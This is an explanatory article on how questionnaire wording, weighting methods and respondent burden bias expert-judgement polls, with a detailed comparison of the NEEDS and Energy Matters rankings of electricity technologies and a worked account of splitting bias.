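# How question design and respondent burden bias expert-judgement polls that compare options

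## What is an expert-judgement poll, and how do answers become a ranking?

An expert-judgement poll is a survey in which specialists give their own estimates, scores or weights because measured data are missing or incomplete. Governments, companies and researchers use such polls to compare options such as power technologies, medical treatments, lines of research or policies, and they often publish the result as a ranking. For example, the European project NEEDS (2004–2009) ranked 26 electricity supply technologies for 2050. No one can measure what a power station of 2050 will cost or how many people it will harm, so these figures have to be estimated. In the Energy Matters poll, run online in 2018, 19 participants scored 13 electricity supply technologies.

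Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) write in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a guide for people who make conservation decisions, that decision makers usually turn to experts because the available evidence is mixed in format, uneven in relevance and too thin to settle the matter. How well experts judge depends on the task. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, are strikingly accurate, but people who forecast decades ahead don't get that feedback. Years of experience and standing among colleagues are poor guides to who will judge well under uncertainty, so inviting more eminent people is not enough to fix a poll about 2050. The way the poll asks its questions also matters, because experts do not have ready-made numbers to report, and their beliefs are "partially shaped by the elicitation procedure", as Wintle and colleagues put it.

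Organisers collect four main kinds of answer: scores, weights, probabilities and dates. A score is a number for how well an option does on a criterion, which is one respect in which the options are compared, such as cost or deaths. A weight is a number for how much a criterion counts in the total. Probabilities and dates are closely related. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, note that an interviewer can fix a value and ask for its probability, or fix a probability and ask for the value. For example, an interviewer can fix the date by asking "How likely is it that a fusion plant will supply a grid by 2050?", or fix the probability at one half by asking "By what year is it as likely as not?" Both answers are points on the same curve of probability against time, and a perfectly consistent respondent would give the same curve either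 way.

### Scores, weights and the weighted sum

Scoring and weighting call for different kinds of knowledge. A radiation specialist may know better than most people how many deaths a technology causes per unit of electricity, but no specialist knows better than anyone else how many hectares of land one death is worth. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British civil service, therefore assigns subject experts to judge how the options perform and people with a stake in the decision to supply the weights. (Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for combining scores and weights on several criteria into one ranking.) One person may do both jobs, but not at the same time, and should set preferences aside when acting as an expert.

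Polls often mix factual estimates with value judgements. If an organiser asks engineers to rate the "safety" of nuclear power out of ten, each score combines an estimate of harm with a feeling about how much that harm matters, and no later analysis can separate them. The Government Analysis Function makes the same complaint about direct rating, in which people place options on a scale that isn't based on any measured quantity. It warns that, in the worst case, this becomes "simple scoring", with little shared understanding of what the scores are based on.

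The standard way to combine the two kinds of number is the weighted sum:

total for an option = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + (weight 3 × score 3) + …

The weights add up to 1. Scores usually run from 0 for the worst level of a criterion to 100 for the best. The table below uses invented scores for three power technologies, A, B and C, on three criteria. The last two columns show the totals under two sets of weights, listed in the order reliability, deaths, land use.

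| Option | Reliability | Few deaths | Little land use | Total, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total, weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 | 62 | 42 |
| B | 40 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 62 |
| C | 0 | 80 | 100 | 44 | 60 |

Under the first set of weights, A earns 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 60 = 62 points and wins. Moving 0.2 of the weight from reliability to deaths drops A from first place to last, even though the scores stay the same. A wins under the first set despite being the deadliest of the three because a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Only the differences between totals are meaningful. A zero marks the worst option in the comparison, not a complete lack of safety, so scores of 80 and 40 don't mean that one option is twice as good as the other.

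The sum also assumes that how much of one criterion a person would give up for another does not depend on the level of a third. If respondents would trade land for reliability only where the death toll is low, simple addition misstates their preferences. According to the Government Analysis Function, a sign of this problem is a respondent who hesitates and says "it depends", and organisers should take that hesitation seriously. An online form with a box for one number gives the respondent nowhere to say it.

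Weights can distort a ranking when respondents set them from the names of the criteria alone. Suppose the deadliest of the three technologies kills 0.04 people per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) and the safest kills 0.02. The scale from 0 to 100 stretches that small gap over its full length. Respondents who see only the word "deaths" will probably weight it heavily, and a difference of 0.02 deaths per terawatt-hour may then decide the ranking. The Government Analysis Function calls weighting by name a common mistake among inexperienced practitioners and recommends swing weighting instead, in which respondents compare the steps from worst to best on each criterion. If they rate the step in reliability at 100, deaths at 60 and land use at 40, dividing each rating by the sum of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

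With many respondents, the organiser must also decide whether to average everybody's scores and weights and then compute a single total, or compute a total for each respondent and average the totals. The two methods give the same result when all respondents share the same weights, but can differ otherwise. Suppose one respondent scores an option 100 on land use and gives land use a weight of 0.4, while another scores it 0 and gives land use a weight of 0. Averaging first makes land use worth 50 × 0.2 = 10 points to the option, while averaging the separate totals makes it worth 20. The choice can matter in practice because people who favour an option on some criterion may well give that criterion more weight. The organiser must then choose between the mean and the median. Wintle and colleagues report that the two often perform about equally well, but the median reduces the influence of anyone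 who enters extreme numbers to move the result.

Some organisers let experts respond to one another before combining their answers. In a Delphi poll, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and comments, and answer again, typically for two or three rounds. The mean or median of the last round becomes the group's result. Structured expert elicitation is a formal, documented process for obtaining experts' beliefs as numbers. An impartial facilitator, who gives no estimates, guides the experts one by one or leads their discussion. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, compared existing guidelines and found that almost none of the recommended choices had experimental support.

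### Random error and bias

A panel's average can miss the truth because of random error, which scatters the answers so that some are too high and some too low, or bias, which pushes them in one direction. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, give an example in which three people guess 12, −14 and 3 for a quantity whose true value is 0. The average squared error of a single guess is 116.33. Squaring keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling. Of the 116.33, 116.22 is variance, the scatter of the guesses around their own mean, and 0.11 is bias, the squared distance from that mean to the truth. The mean, 0.33, is very nearly right because the scatter cancels. If a leading question added 10 to every guess, the variance would stay at 116.22, but the bias would rise to about 107 and the mean would be wrong by more than 10.

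Fiechter and Kornell then measured the two parts in an experiment. They showed 63 online participants boxes of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds each and asked how many there had been. As they averaged more people's estimates, the squared error (as a proportion of the true number) fell along the curve 0.10/t + 0.045, where t is the number of people. Only the first term shrinks as people are added. The square root of the second is about 0.21, so even an unlimited crowd would have missed by roughly a fifth. In a second experiment, participants first did 12 practice trials in which they learned the right answers, and the second term dropped to 0.003, a miss of about 5 per cent. The change in procedure therefore reduced an error that adding participants could not. However, estimating asterisks is very different from forecasting the price of electricity, and the training worked because the experimenters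 had true answers to train with.

Extra experts also help less than they seem to when they share biases. In the model in *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), if the correlation between judges' biases is ρ, then k judges remove bias only as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Twelve judges with similar training and a correlation of 0.9 therefore remove bias only as well as 12 / 10.9, or about 1.1, independent judges. Their random error still falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel's answers look more precise but stay nearly as biased as a single judge's.

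A questionnaire can produce this kind of shared error because every respondent reads the same wording. If that wording favours one technology, polling a hundred people instead of nineteen makes the result more precise but does not remove the bias.

An odd ranking can come from individual taste and chance rather than from the questionnaire. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, and Arbuzov uses the results to test the model. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5 per cent in 2014 and 50.6 per cent in 2021. With only a few judges per paper, taste and chance were enough to change about half the list. So when two small polls disagree, the disagreement alone is weak evidence against either set of questions.

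Respondent burden is the time, effort and difficulty that a questionnaire imposes on the person answering it. *Response Burden* (Yan and Williams, 2022) traces the modern discussion to the survey researcher Norman Bradburn, who in 1977 named four sources: length, the effort of answering, how often researchers come back, and stress. Yan and Williams use the term only for the respondent's negative feelings, and treat length and difficulty as causes of those feelings. The distinction matters because one study in their review, of people doing tasks on an app, found that the number of tasks and the time they took were only loosely related to how burdened people felt. Expert polls get long quickly. In a poll on 13 options, each criterion adds 13 scores, so ten criteria require 130. People who feel burdened are more likely to break off, skip questions, or satisfice, which means giving an acceptable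 answer with little thought.

### Detecting bias when nobody knows the true answer

Bias is a distance from the truth, which nobody knows in most expert polls. Researchers get around this in three ways, each of which gives a different kind of evidence.

In a split-sample experiment, the organiser gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Wintle and colleagues cite a typical result in which experts asked about mortality and experts asked about survival gave different estimates of how well an action works, although each figure determines the other. Because the groups are random, a gap larger than chance would produce is strong evidence that the wording caused it, even when the true answer is unknown. But the experiment cannot show which version is closer to the truth. Both may be far off, and any bias they share cancels out of the comparison. Small polls can also detect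 only large gaps. In a poll of 19 respondents, split into groups of nine and ten, the two averages must differ by nearly a full standard deviation (the typical spread between individual answers) for the usual statistical test to distinguish the gap from chance. With 400 respondents, a fifth of a standard deviation is enough.

An organiser can measure the size and direction of experts' errors by mixing in "seed" questions, whose answers are on record or will be known by the time of the analysis. Much of what researchers know about overconfidence comes from such checks. When people give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value, it typically does so half the time or less, according to Wintle and colleagues. Falconer and colleagues report studies of experts in which 95 per cent ranges contained the true value as little as 65 per cent of the time. Errors on seed questions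 may not carry over to the other questions. An engineer who knows today's price of wind power may be recalling a published figure, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how well the same engineer can estimate the price in 2050. Still, in a review of 73 studies that Wintle and colleagues cite, weighting experts by their performance on seed questions beat equal weights in 74 per cent of cases, which gives some reason to think that performance carries over. Seed questions also do not show what caused an error. If the experts all guess too high, the wording may be to blame, or the whole profession may hold an outdated belief.

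An organiser can check answers for logical consistency without a second group of respondents or outside data. A respondent who gives fusion power a 30 per cent chance of reaching the grid by 2050, and then says it is as likely as not to do so by 2045, has contradicted themselves. So has anyone who rates two events together as more probable than one of them alone, a common error called the conjunction fallacy. Weights can be checked in the same way. If reliability matters twice as much as deaths, and deaths three times as much as land use, then reliability should matter six times as much as land use. Ten criteria form 45 pairs, and nine well-chosen comparisons are enough to fix all the weights. The other 36 can serve as checks, but each adds a question for the respondent.

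A contradiction shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. A single contradiction may be random error, but many respondents contradicting themselves in the same direction suggests bias. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Bojke and colleagues list several meanings of "validity" in an elicitation, including that the numbers capture what the experts believe, that they match reality, and that they are coherent with one another. A respondent who expects every technology to cost half its actual cost can pass every test of coherence.

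## Why did two polls rank the same power technologies so differently?

The NEEDS and Energy Matters polls produced nearly opposite results. NEEDS ranked rooftop solar panels first and nuclear power sixth among the seven kinds of technology both polls covered. Energy Matters ranked nuclear power first and solar panels eleventh of 13. Mearns and Sornette (2021), in *Comparing electricity generation technologies based on multiple criteria scores*, blame the NEEDS questionnaire, which they consider repetitive, slanted against nuclear power and nearly impossible to answer. They ran the Energy Matters poll, so they are not neutral critics. Some of their criticisms are sound, but others rest on a mistake about who answered which questions.

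### How NEEDS arrived at its ranking

NEEDS, a project partly funded by the European Union, ran for 54 months from September 2004. One branch compared 26 technologies that France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland might use to generate electricity in 2050: two nuclear reactors, ten plants burning coal or lignite (brown coal), seven plants and fuel cells running on natural gas or gas made from wood, two plants burning poplar or straw, four kinds of solar power, and offshore wind. The team ranked them once by total cost, which is the cost of generating the electricity plus "external" costs, such as illness from air pollution, converted into money. It also ranked them by multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), using 11 environmental, 9 economic and 16 social indicators.

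The project ran three online surveys, and the critique of NEEDS concerns Survey II and Survey III. Survey II tested a draft list of 40 indicators in the winter of 2007–08. Burgherr, Hirschberg and Schenler (2008), in *Implementation, evaluation and reporting on the survey on criteria and indicators*, report that 275 people completed it. Respondents judged how relevant each indicator was, whether the final list should include it, and whether it belonged under a different heading, but they did not rate any technologies. One respondent complained that the indicators were hard to judge without a list of the technologies the project would compare. The final list had 36 indicators.

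The team then needed a value for every technology on every indicator in each country. Schenler, Hirschberg and Burgherr's *NEEDS Database Report* describes how project partners filled a table of 4 countries × 26 technologies × 36 indicators, or 3,744 entries. They left out technologies that made no sense in a country, such as offshore wind in landlocked Switzerland. Most of the environmental figures came from life-cycle analysis, which adds up a technology's effects from mining to disposal. For 11 of the 16 social indicators there was nothing to measure, so the project telephoned social experts and asked what public attitudes would be in 2050. The telephone survey had not covered plants that burn poplar or straw, so the analysts gave them solar power's values for some social indicators, such as conflict, and coal's values for others, such as noise.

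Survey III asked respondents for their preferences only after this. According to the NEEDS user guide, the left side of the screen showed a chart with every technology already plotted on every indicator, from worst to best. The right side had rows of eight buttons for rating each criterion's importance. The leftmost button set a criterion's weight to 0, and the others ran from "vastly less important than average" to "vastly more important", with values of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 16.

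The software turned these choices into weights by working down a tree of criteria. The user guide gives an example in which a respondent leaves environment, economy and society at "average", so each gets a weight of 1/3. Within environment, the respondent rates resources and climate 2 each, and ecosystems and waste 1/2 each. Dividing by the sum of these ratings, 5, gives resources 0.4 of the environment weight. Energy then gets 0.8 of the resources weight, and fossil fuels get 0.8 of the energy weight. The fossil-fuel indicator's final weight is 1/3 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.085.

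After the respondent pressed "Solve", the program displayed a ranking of the technologies. The respondent could then change the weights and solve again as often as they liked. The project collected only each person's last version, and 159 people supplied one.

*Final report on sustainability assessment of advanced electricity supply options* (Schenler, Hirschberg and colleagues, 2009) describes the ranking method, which compares technologies two at a time and gives extra importance to bad results. The gap between the worst value on an indicator and the halfway point counts about three times as much as the gap between the halfway point and the best value. This lowers the rank of technologies that do very well on some indicators and very badly on others, as nuclear power does. When the team reran the calculation with a weighted sum instead, the nuclear reactors ranked much better.

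### How the Energy Matters poll arrived at its ranking

Energy Matters was an energy blog that Mearns had run since 2013, with about 200 regular commenters. Mearns and Sornette liked the multi-criteria approach of NEEDS but wanted something simpler, so they chose 12 criteria in five groups:

- health (fatalities, chronic illness)
- environment (environmental costs, carbon dioxide, land footprint)
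- grid (costs to the grid, benefits to the grid)
- economics (taxes raised, subsidies paid, cost of energy)
- resources (availability, and energy return on energy invested, which is the energy a source delivers for each unit spent on building and running it)

Participants scored each technology on each criterion from 1 (good) to 10 (bad), which makes 12 × 13 = 156 scores per person. The poll covered one technology a day, starting with coal on 19 March 2018 and ending with tidal stream, which uses underwater turbines, on 11 April. Participants posted their scores in the blog's comments and could explain them. Mearns and Sornette had hoped for 20 to 40 participants, and 19 scored most rounds. The results exclude five others who scored only one or two technologies.

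A technology's total is the sum of its 12 average scores, so the best possible total is 12 and the worst is 120. Participants also gave each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 5. Because these weights barely changed the order, Mearns and Sornette based their conclusions on unweighted totals.

The two polls differed most in what they asked participants to judge. In the Energy Matters poll, participants judged how well each technology performs, and every criterion counted equally. In NEEDS, analysts and consulted experts judged performance, and the survey respondents decided how much each criterion counted.

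### The two rankings side by side

Seven kinds of technology appear in both polls. Mearns and Sornette report that NEEDS ranked solar power in the top two places and nuclear power sixth. Schenler and colleagues found that coal technologies performed worst, so coal comes last. The other three fall in between, and their order depends on which version of each technology one picks.

| Technology | Energy Matters total (lower is better) | Energy Matters place among the seven | NEEDS place among the seven |
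|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 32.6 | 1 | 6 |
| Natural gas | 34.6 | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Coal | 53.3 | 3 | 7 |
| Solar thermal | 63.9 | 4 | 2 |
| Wind | 67.2 | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Solar panels | 70.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Biomass | 73.6 | 7 | 3 to 5 |

The NEEDS winner was a rooftop panel made of cadmium telluride, a thin-film material. Hydroelectric power, which came third in the Energy Matters poll with 34.9, was not on the NEEDS list.

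Mearns and Sornette's main evidence against the NEEDS ranking is its poor match with the project's own cost estimates. They measure the match with R², which runs from 0 for no straight-line relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Between the NEEDS multi-criteria results and NEEDS total costs, R² was below 0.1, and the slight relationship was in the wrong direction. Between the Energy Matters totals and the same costs, R² was 0.57 across the seven shared technologies and 0.93 without natural gas. They attribute the poor fit for gas to high gas prices while NEEDS was running, which made gas almost twice as expensive as nuclear power in the project's estimates for 2050.

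That explanation is plausible, but a figure of 0.93 from six points, after dropping the worst-fitting one, is weak evidence for it. Participants also scored cost of energy directly, along with subsidies, taxes and costs to the grid, so their totals were likely to resemble a cost ranking anyway. The comparison shows that the Energy Matters poll measured something close to cost, but not whether cost is the right standard.

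NEEDS's cost ranking also depended on the value placed on damage from greenhouse gases. In the table that Mearns and Sornette used, which has a low value, two nuclear reactors come first, a plain lignite plant third and the cadmium-telluride panel fifteenth. Schenler and colleagues published another version with a higher value, which favours coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide over those that do not. They note that the position of fossil fuels relative to solar and wind depends strongly on which value is used.

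### Did respondents face 936 impossible questions?

Mearns and Sornette multiply 26 technologies by 36 criteria and conclude that NEEDS respondents had to answer 936 nearly impossible questions. Elsewhere they multiply by the 40 draft indicators and get 1,040. One of their examples is an indicator for scarce metals, which converts every metal a technology uses into an equivalent weight of antimony per kilowatt-hour. Another is deaths in severe accidents. They calculate that if a large nuclear plant had one accident in 40 years and it killed five people, the answer would be about 0.000000000016 deaths per kilowatt-hour, a number too small for anyone to judge sensibly.

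Respondents did not have to work out the antimony or accident figures, because the analysts had already done so and the program had plotted them on the chart. Respondents only had to say how much the use of scarce metals, or deaths in accidents, should count. Mearns and Sornette partly acknowledge this in their summary, writing that participants only ranked the technologies on each criterion. That still overstates the task, because respondents did not rank the technologies at all.

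Judging by the tree of criteria in the database report, the NEEDS form had just under 60 rows of buttons, and a respondent could leave any of them at "average". An Energy Matters participant who scored every technology therefore gave more than twice as many answers as a NEEDS respondent who filled in the form once. Still, Schenler and colleagues admit that the NEEDS interface was a barrier for many people, and that the word "survey" had not prepared them for how long the exercise would take.

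The same mistake undermines the criticism that NEEDS left it unclear whether people should calculate or judge their answers. The criticism relies on a statement that values came from "analysis or by expert judgment", which describes how the project obtained its data and was not an instruction to respondents. The database report marks most of the judged indicators as ordinal, meaning that their values only show an order from better to worse.

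The complaint about difficulty does apply to the social experts surveyed by telephone, who had to predict how Europeans would feel about each technology more than 40 years later. Mearns and Sornette are right to doubt that anyone can do this. The predictions became 11 of the 36 indicators, and on the chart they looked as reliable as the measured ones. In Survey II, 32 per cent of respondents found the questions difficult to answer. This figure probably understates the problem, since people who found the questions impossible were more likely to give up and not be counted.

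Mearns and Sornette also miss a more serious weakness. Respondents used buttons beside each criterion's name to rate its importance compared with "average". This encouraged them to weight criteria by name, which the Government Analysis Function warns against. The chart also drew the gap between worst and best at full width for every criterion, however large the gap really was. Respondents could see the real values by moving the cursor over a dot, but were not asked to consider them.

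### Was the list of criteria slanted?

The objection that some criteria are technology-specific is much better supported. Mearns and Sornette say four indicators are plainly aimed at nuclear power: uranium use, land contaminated by radioactive accidents, radioactive waste, and proliferation, which is the risk that someone will divert nuclear material to make weapons. The database report describes the land-contamination indicator as restricted to nuclear power and defines proliferation in terms of the nuclear chain. Nearly every other technology automatically gets a perfect result on indicators like these.

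The indicators also go against the project's own rules. Schenler and colleagues list requirements for a good set of indicators, one of which is to avoid yes-or-no indicators, including those where one or two options lie far from all the rest. In the same list, they warn that overlapping indicators may introduce bias. Yet a major nuclear accident could count against nuclear power under land contamination, maximum fatalities, perceived accident risk and the effects of a terrorist attack.

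Some respondents to Survey II noticed this. One wrote that the questionnaire favoured renewable energy, that even nuclear fusion would do badly on it, and that several of its proposed criteria hardly differed from one another. Another said that for certain questions it quickly became obvious which technology the indicator was for. A third suggested counting terrorism under accidents, since the cause of a disaster makes little difference to its victims. Burgherr and colleagues reproduce these comments in full but conclude that the proposed set was "comprehensive and accurate". A large majority of respondents approved of the general approach, though 44 per cent thought there were too many indicators.

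How much these indicators mattered depends on their weights, which Mearns and Sornette do not work out. If a respondent left every button at "average", the tree of criteria would give radioactive waste about 4.2 per cent of the total weight, uranium and land contamination about 2.1 per cent each, and proliferation 0.7 per cent. Together they make up roughly 9 per cent, enough to affect a close ranking but well short of controlling the result. Another complaint was that only one question dealt with the cost of generating electricity, but that indicator had a default weight of 11 per cent, the largest of the 36. Cost of energy counts for less in the unweighted Energy Matters total, at one twelfth, or 8 per cent.

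A few of the alleged biases disappear when one reads the definitions. Mearns and Sornette object that indicators for "normal operation" ignore the pollution from building power stations, which would favour solar and wind power. But the definitions cover each technology's whole chain, and "normal operation" only distinguishes everyday effects from accidents. Mearns and Sornette also mark the indicator for large oil spills as one that applies only to oil and gas. None of the 26 technologies burned oil, though, so all of them did equally well on it.

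They also criticise NEEDS for ranking solar thermal power second for countries such as Germany and Switzerland, where the sun is too weak for it. But the analysts had removed it from both countries' lists for that reason.

### Could respondents steer the result?

Mearns and Sornette argue that because the program showed respondents their ranking and let them change their weights, people could keep adjusting until their favourite technology came out on top. On that argument, NEEDS might as well have asked them directly whether they were for or against nuclear power, fossil fuels and renewables. The designers saw the adjustment as a way of learning, and hoped that a respondent who disliked a ranking would look at the trade-offs behind it and reach a more consistent view. The user guide told people that "technology choices should be based on indicator preferences, and not vice versa", but it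 also suggested trying different weights to see which ones favoured renewable, nuclear or fossil technologies.

This may have happened, but nobody has shown that it did. The program stored every version a respondent made, but the project analysed only the last. Comparing the first and last versions would have shown whether people moved steadily towards one technology. A split-sample experiment that hid the ranking from a randomly chosen half of the respondents would have been a better test.

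The stronger accusation, that the approach seems "intended to produce the outcomes reached", does not fit the evidence, because a questionnaire rigged against nuclear power would not let it rank top. Schenler and colleagues report that nuclear power does rank top if a respondent weights the three main headings equally and, within them, stresses climate, ecosystems, measurable risks and low prices. It drops sharply if the respondent stresses radioactive waste, fear of accidents and terrorism.

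Mearns and Sornette also suspect that the mix of respondents affected the results. They point out that 61.5 per cent of Survey II respondents were academics, and argue that European energy academics lean towards renewables. But in that survey, researchers working on nuclear energy (11.6 per cent of respondents) outnumbered those working on renewables (9.5 per cent). In Survey III, Schenler and colleagues found no strong links between respondents' preferences and their profession, country, age or education. This is only weak evidence that the mix of respondents didn't matter, because 94 of the 120 respondents whose group was known were academics or consultants, leaving few others to compare them with.

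### What the NEEDS side replied

In 2018 Mearns and Sornette sent an early version of their paper to Stefan Hirschberg of the Paul Scherrer Institute, the Swiss research centre that led this part of NEEDS. Hirschberg replied that their conclusion rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding". Total cost largely leaves out the social side of sustainability, and it gives a euro of generating cost the same weight as a euro of external cost. The multi-criteria method includes social questions and lets people disagree about what matters. The two rankings were therefore bound to differ, as the project had expected from the start.

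The reply is sound but incomplete. A low R² between the multi-criteria and cost rankings does not show that the survey failed, because there would have been no point in producing a multi-criteria ranking that simply copied the cost ranking. *Measuring Sustainability of Electricity Supply Technologies*, by Hirschberg, Schenler and colleagues, likewise attributes nuclear power's lower position mainly to social aspects that external costs do not reflect.

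But the reply defends only the use of social criteria in general, not the particular ones NEEDS chose. Hirschberg also wrote that total cost was not generally accepted as a measure of sustainability, particularly for nuclear energy. Mearns and Sornette took this as a sign that the project team wanted a different answer. It could equally mean that the team wanted to include widely held objections. Either way, designers who introduce a method because people object to one option's good result need to take special care that the new criteria treat that option fairly.

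### Causes outside the questionnaire

The two polls would probably have disagreed even with flawless questionnaires, because their scopes differed. NEEDS covered technologies in four European countries in 2050, while participants in the Energy Matters poll were supposed to judge each technology's whole supply system worldwide, as it was in 2018.

The polls also used the same names for different technologies. The biomass plants in NEEDS burned poplar and straw and supplied both heat and electricity. Energy Matters participants scored wood pellets shipped from North America to converted coal plants in Europe, which takes additional fuel. NEEDS covered only offshore wind, while the Energy Matters poll covered all wind power.

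Assumptions about future prices had a similar effect. The NEEDS database used a "realistic-optimistic" scenario for 2050, in which renewables become much cheaper and solar power drastically cheaper. According to the database report, contributors did not define the scenario consistently, so the degree of optimism may vary between technologies. The scenario helps to explain why solar power did so much better in NEEDS than in a poll about 2018, but it cannot explain the gap between NEEDS's own two rankings, since both used the same future costs.

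The polls also weighted their criteria differently. NEEDS respondents gave median weights of about 48 per cent to the environment, 25 per cent to the economy and 18 per cent to society. (Medians need not add up to 100.) In the Energy Matters poll, health and environment made up 5 of the 12 criteria, or 42 per cent. The other 58 per cent covered the grid, economics and resources, where solar and wind power scored badly.

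Schenler and colleagues statistically grouped the NEEDS respondents by the similarity of their weights, which separated 11 people from the other 148. The 11 cared more about the economy, especially generating cost. Nuclear and coal plants ranked far higher in their results and renewables ranked lower, although the data on every technology were the same. So part of the gap between the polls is a disagreement about values, which rewording the questions would not remove.

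The rankings also differed because the polls treated dependence on the weather differently. NEEDS compared each technology in isolation, with indicators for how predictable and available its output was. Schenler and colleagues say that decision makers would still need to consider how the technologies work together in a power system. Mearns and Sornette object that this leaves out the cost of storage or backup for solar power, which is a fair criticism of a ranking that puts solar power first. Participants in Mearns and Sornette's own poll were supposed to include such costs. On its 1-to-10 scale, solar panels scored 8.3 for costs to the grid, against 2.3 for nuclear power.

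Finally, the Energy Matters participants had their own view of the facts. Across the five health and environment criteria, they rated natural gas slightly better than wind power, with totals of 18.5 and 20.1 (lower is better). They rated wind better on carbon dioxide but much worse on land use.

### The same questions put to the Energy Matters poll

Mearns and Sornette criticise NEEDS for its unrepresentative respondents, but their own participants were volunteers from the readership of one blog. Mearns moderated its comments and excluded people judged to hold extreme views. Mearns and Sornette report that the participants' sympathies ranged from nuclear power to renewables to coal, but not how many held each view. The 19 participants included several engineers and geologists, but also a pharmacist, a biologist and a philosopher of science. Curious outsiders can be well informed, but including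 them seems inconsistent with the complaint that NEEDS let people from outside the energy field take part.

Mearns and Sornette's main argument that such a small group was enough is that the average usually settled after about five scores. That shows the participants agreed with one another, which readers of the same blog might do whether or not they were right. They also posted their scores in a public comments section, where later participants could read earlier scores before giving their own. Mearns and Sornette acknowledge that a different group of experts might produce quite different results.

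Every Energy Matters criterion applies to all 13 technologies, unlike some in NEEDS, and this is a real improvement. But a list can also favour an option by leaving out what it does badly. The Energy Matters list has no separate criteria for long-lived waste, contamination after accidents or the spread of nuclear weapons, all of which are real concerns. A participant who cared about nuclear waste could only count it under "environmental costs", along with other harms, from mining to bird deaths.

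Some of the criteria that were included can also be criticised as slanted. Taxes and subsidies are government decisions, and are poor evidence of how good a technology is. A government that wants to build up a new industry will subsidise it, so a criterion that penalises subsidies will tend to penalise new technologies. Subsidies also overlap with cost. Mearns and Sornette report an R² of 0.83 between participants' scores for the two, and of 0.97 between scores for costs to the grid and benefits to the grid. These figures do show that participants were consistent, as Mearns and Sornette argue, but they also mean that the poll counted some strengths and weaknesses more than once, which is what Mearns and Sornette accuse NEEDS of doing. They acknowledge that some duplication was unavoidable, and defend the two grid criteria on the grounds that one covers engineering benefits and the other covers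 financial costs.

Participants gave the lowest weights to taxes, fatalities, land footprint and subsidies, and the highest to energy return, resource availability and chronic illness. The published totals nevertheless count taxes raised as much as chronic illness. The weighting scheme also limited how strongly participants could favour one criterion, since none could count more than five times as much as another. In a pilot, Mearns and Sornette let participants divide 100 points freely, and most of the points went to two or three criteria, which differed from person to person. The researchers rejected this method because it defeated the purpose of using many criteria. But if the pilot reflected participants' real priorities, equal weights hide them.

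The poll also did not specify how participants should arrive at their answers. It asked for expert judgement, but someone who remembered or looked up a published cost could turn it into a score, and the paper does not report who did. The paper describes only the two ends of the scale, so each participant had to decide what a 4 or a 7 meant.

The scope also varied. Participants were supposed to judge the whole world, but they scored diesel as backup generators used in Britain and biomass as an industry that ships pellets to Europe. Mearns and Sornette then read too much into the totals when they suggest that wind, with about twice the points of the three leading technologies, might be only half as good. Ratios between these totals mean no more than ratios between weighted sums, because they depend on where the scale starts. Wind is 55.2 points above the best possible total of 12 and nuclear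 power is 20.6 above it, which is a ratio of 2.7 instead of about 2.

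## How do repeated or technology-specific criteria change which option wins?

When an organiser adds up scores across criteria, a topic's influence depends partly on how many criteria cover it. Two specialists who agree on every fact and value could still get different winners if one used a list with one safety criterion and the other used a list with three. Splitting bias is the rise in a topic's total weight when someone divides it into more criteria.

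When all criteria count equally, as they did in the published Energy Matters totals, each of n criteria has a weight of 1/n. If the organiser splits one criterion into m parts, the list grows to n + m − 1 criteria, and the split topic counts for m / (n + m − 1). In a list of 12, a topic's share rises from 8 per cent to 15 per cent when it is split into two criteria, and to 27 per cent when it is split into four.

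Asking about the same criterion twice can change which option wins. Suppose technology X scores 9 out of 10 on cost and 4 on safety, while technology Y scores 6 on both. If the scores are added up, X wins by 13 to 12, but if the poll includes a second safety question that gets the same scores, Y wins by 18 to 17.

| Criteria | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, safety | (9 + 4) / 2 = 6.5 | (6 + 6) / 2 = 6.0 | X |
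| Cost, safety of workers, safety of the public | (9 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 5.67 | (6 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 6.0 | Y |

The facts are the same in both rows. If safety has a share s of the total weight, X scores 9 − 5s and Y always scores 6, so Y wins when s is above 0.6. Splitting safety in two raises its share from 0.5 to 0.67. Splitting cost instead would have widened X's lead to 7.33 against 6. A split can make the leading option lose only if that option scores lower than its rival on the divided topic, so anyone who knows the rough scores can tell which topics they would need to divide to change the winner.

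### Why respondents don't correct for it

Equal weights make the shift automatic. Respondents who set their own weights could avoid it by giving each part of a divided topic a smaller weight, so that the topic's total stays the same. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested whether people do this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. Participants weighted problems with three objectives, which were divided into three, four, five or six criteria in different versions. The more detailed parts of a problem got significantly more weight under several methods of asking for weights. If one of three equally important objectives is split into two criteria, its total weight should still be a third, but weighting all four criteria equally raises it to half.

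Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found a less consistent effect in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*. Dividing a criterion sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. They link such effects to respondents whose numbers show only the order of the criteria, not how much more one matters than another. For example, a respondent who puts safety above cost might write 100 for safety and 80 for cost, which gives safety 56 per cent of the weight. If safety is split into two criteria, the same respondent might write 100 and 90 for those and 80 for cost, which gives safety 70 per cent even though the respondent's opinion hasn't changed.

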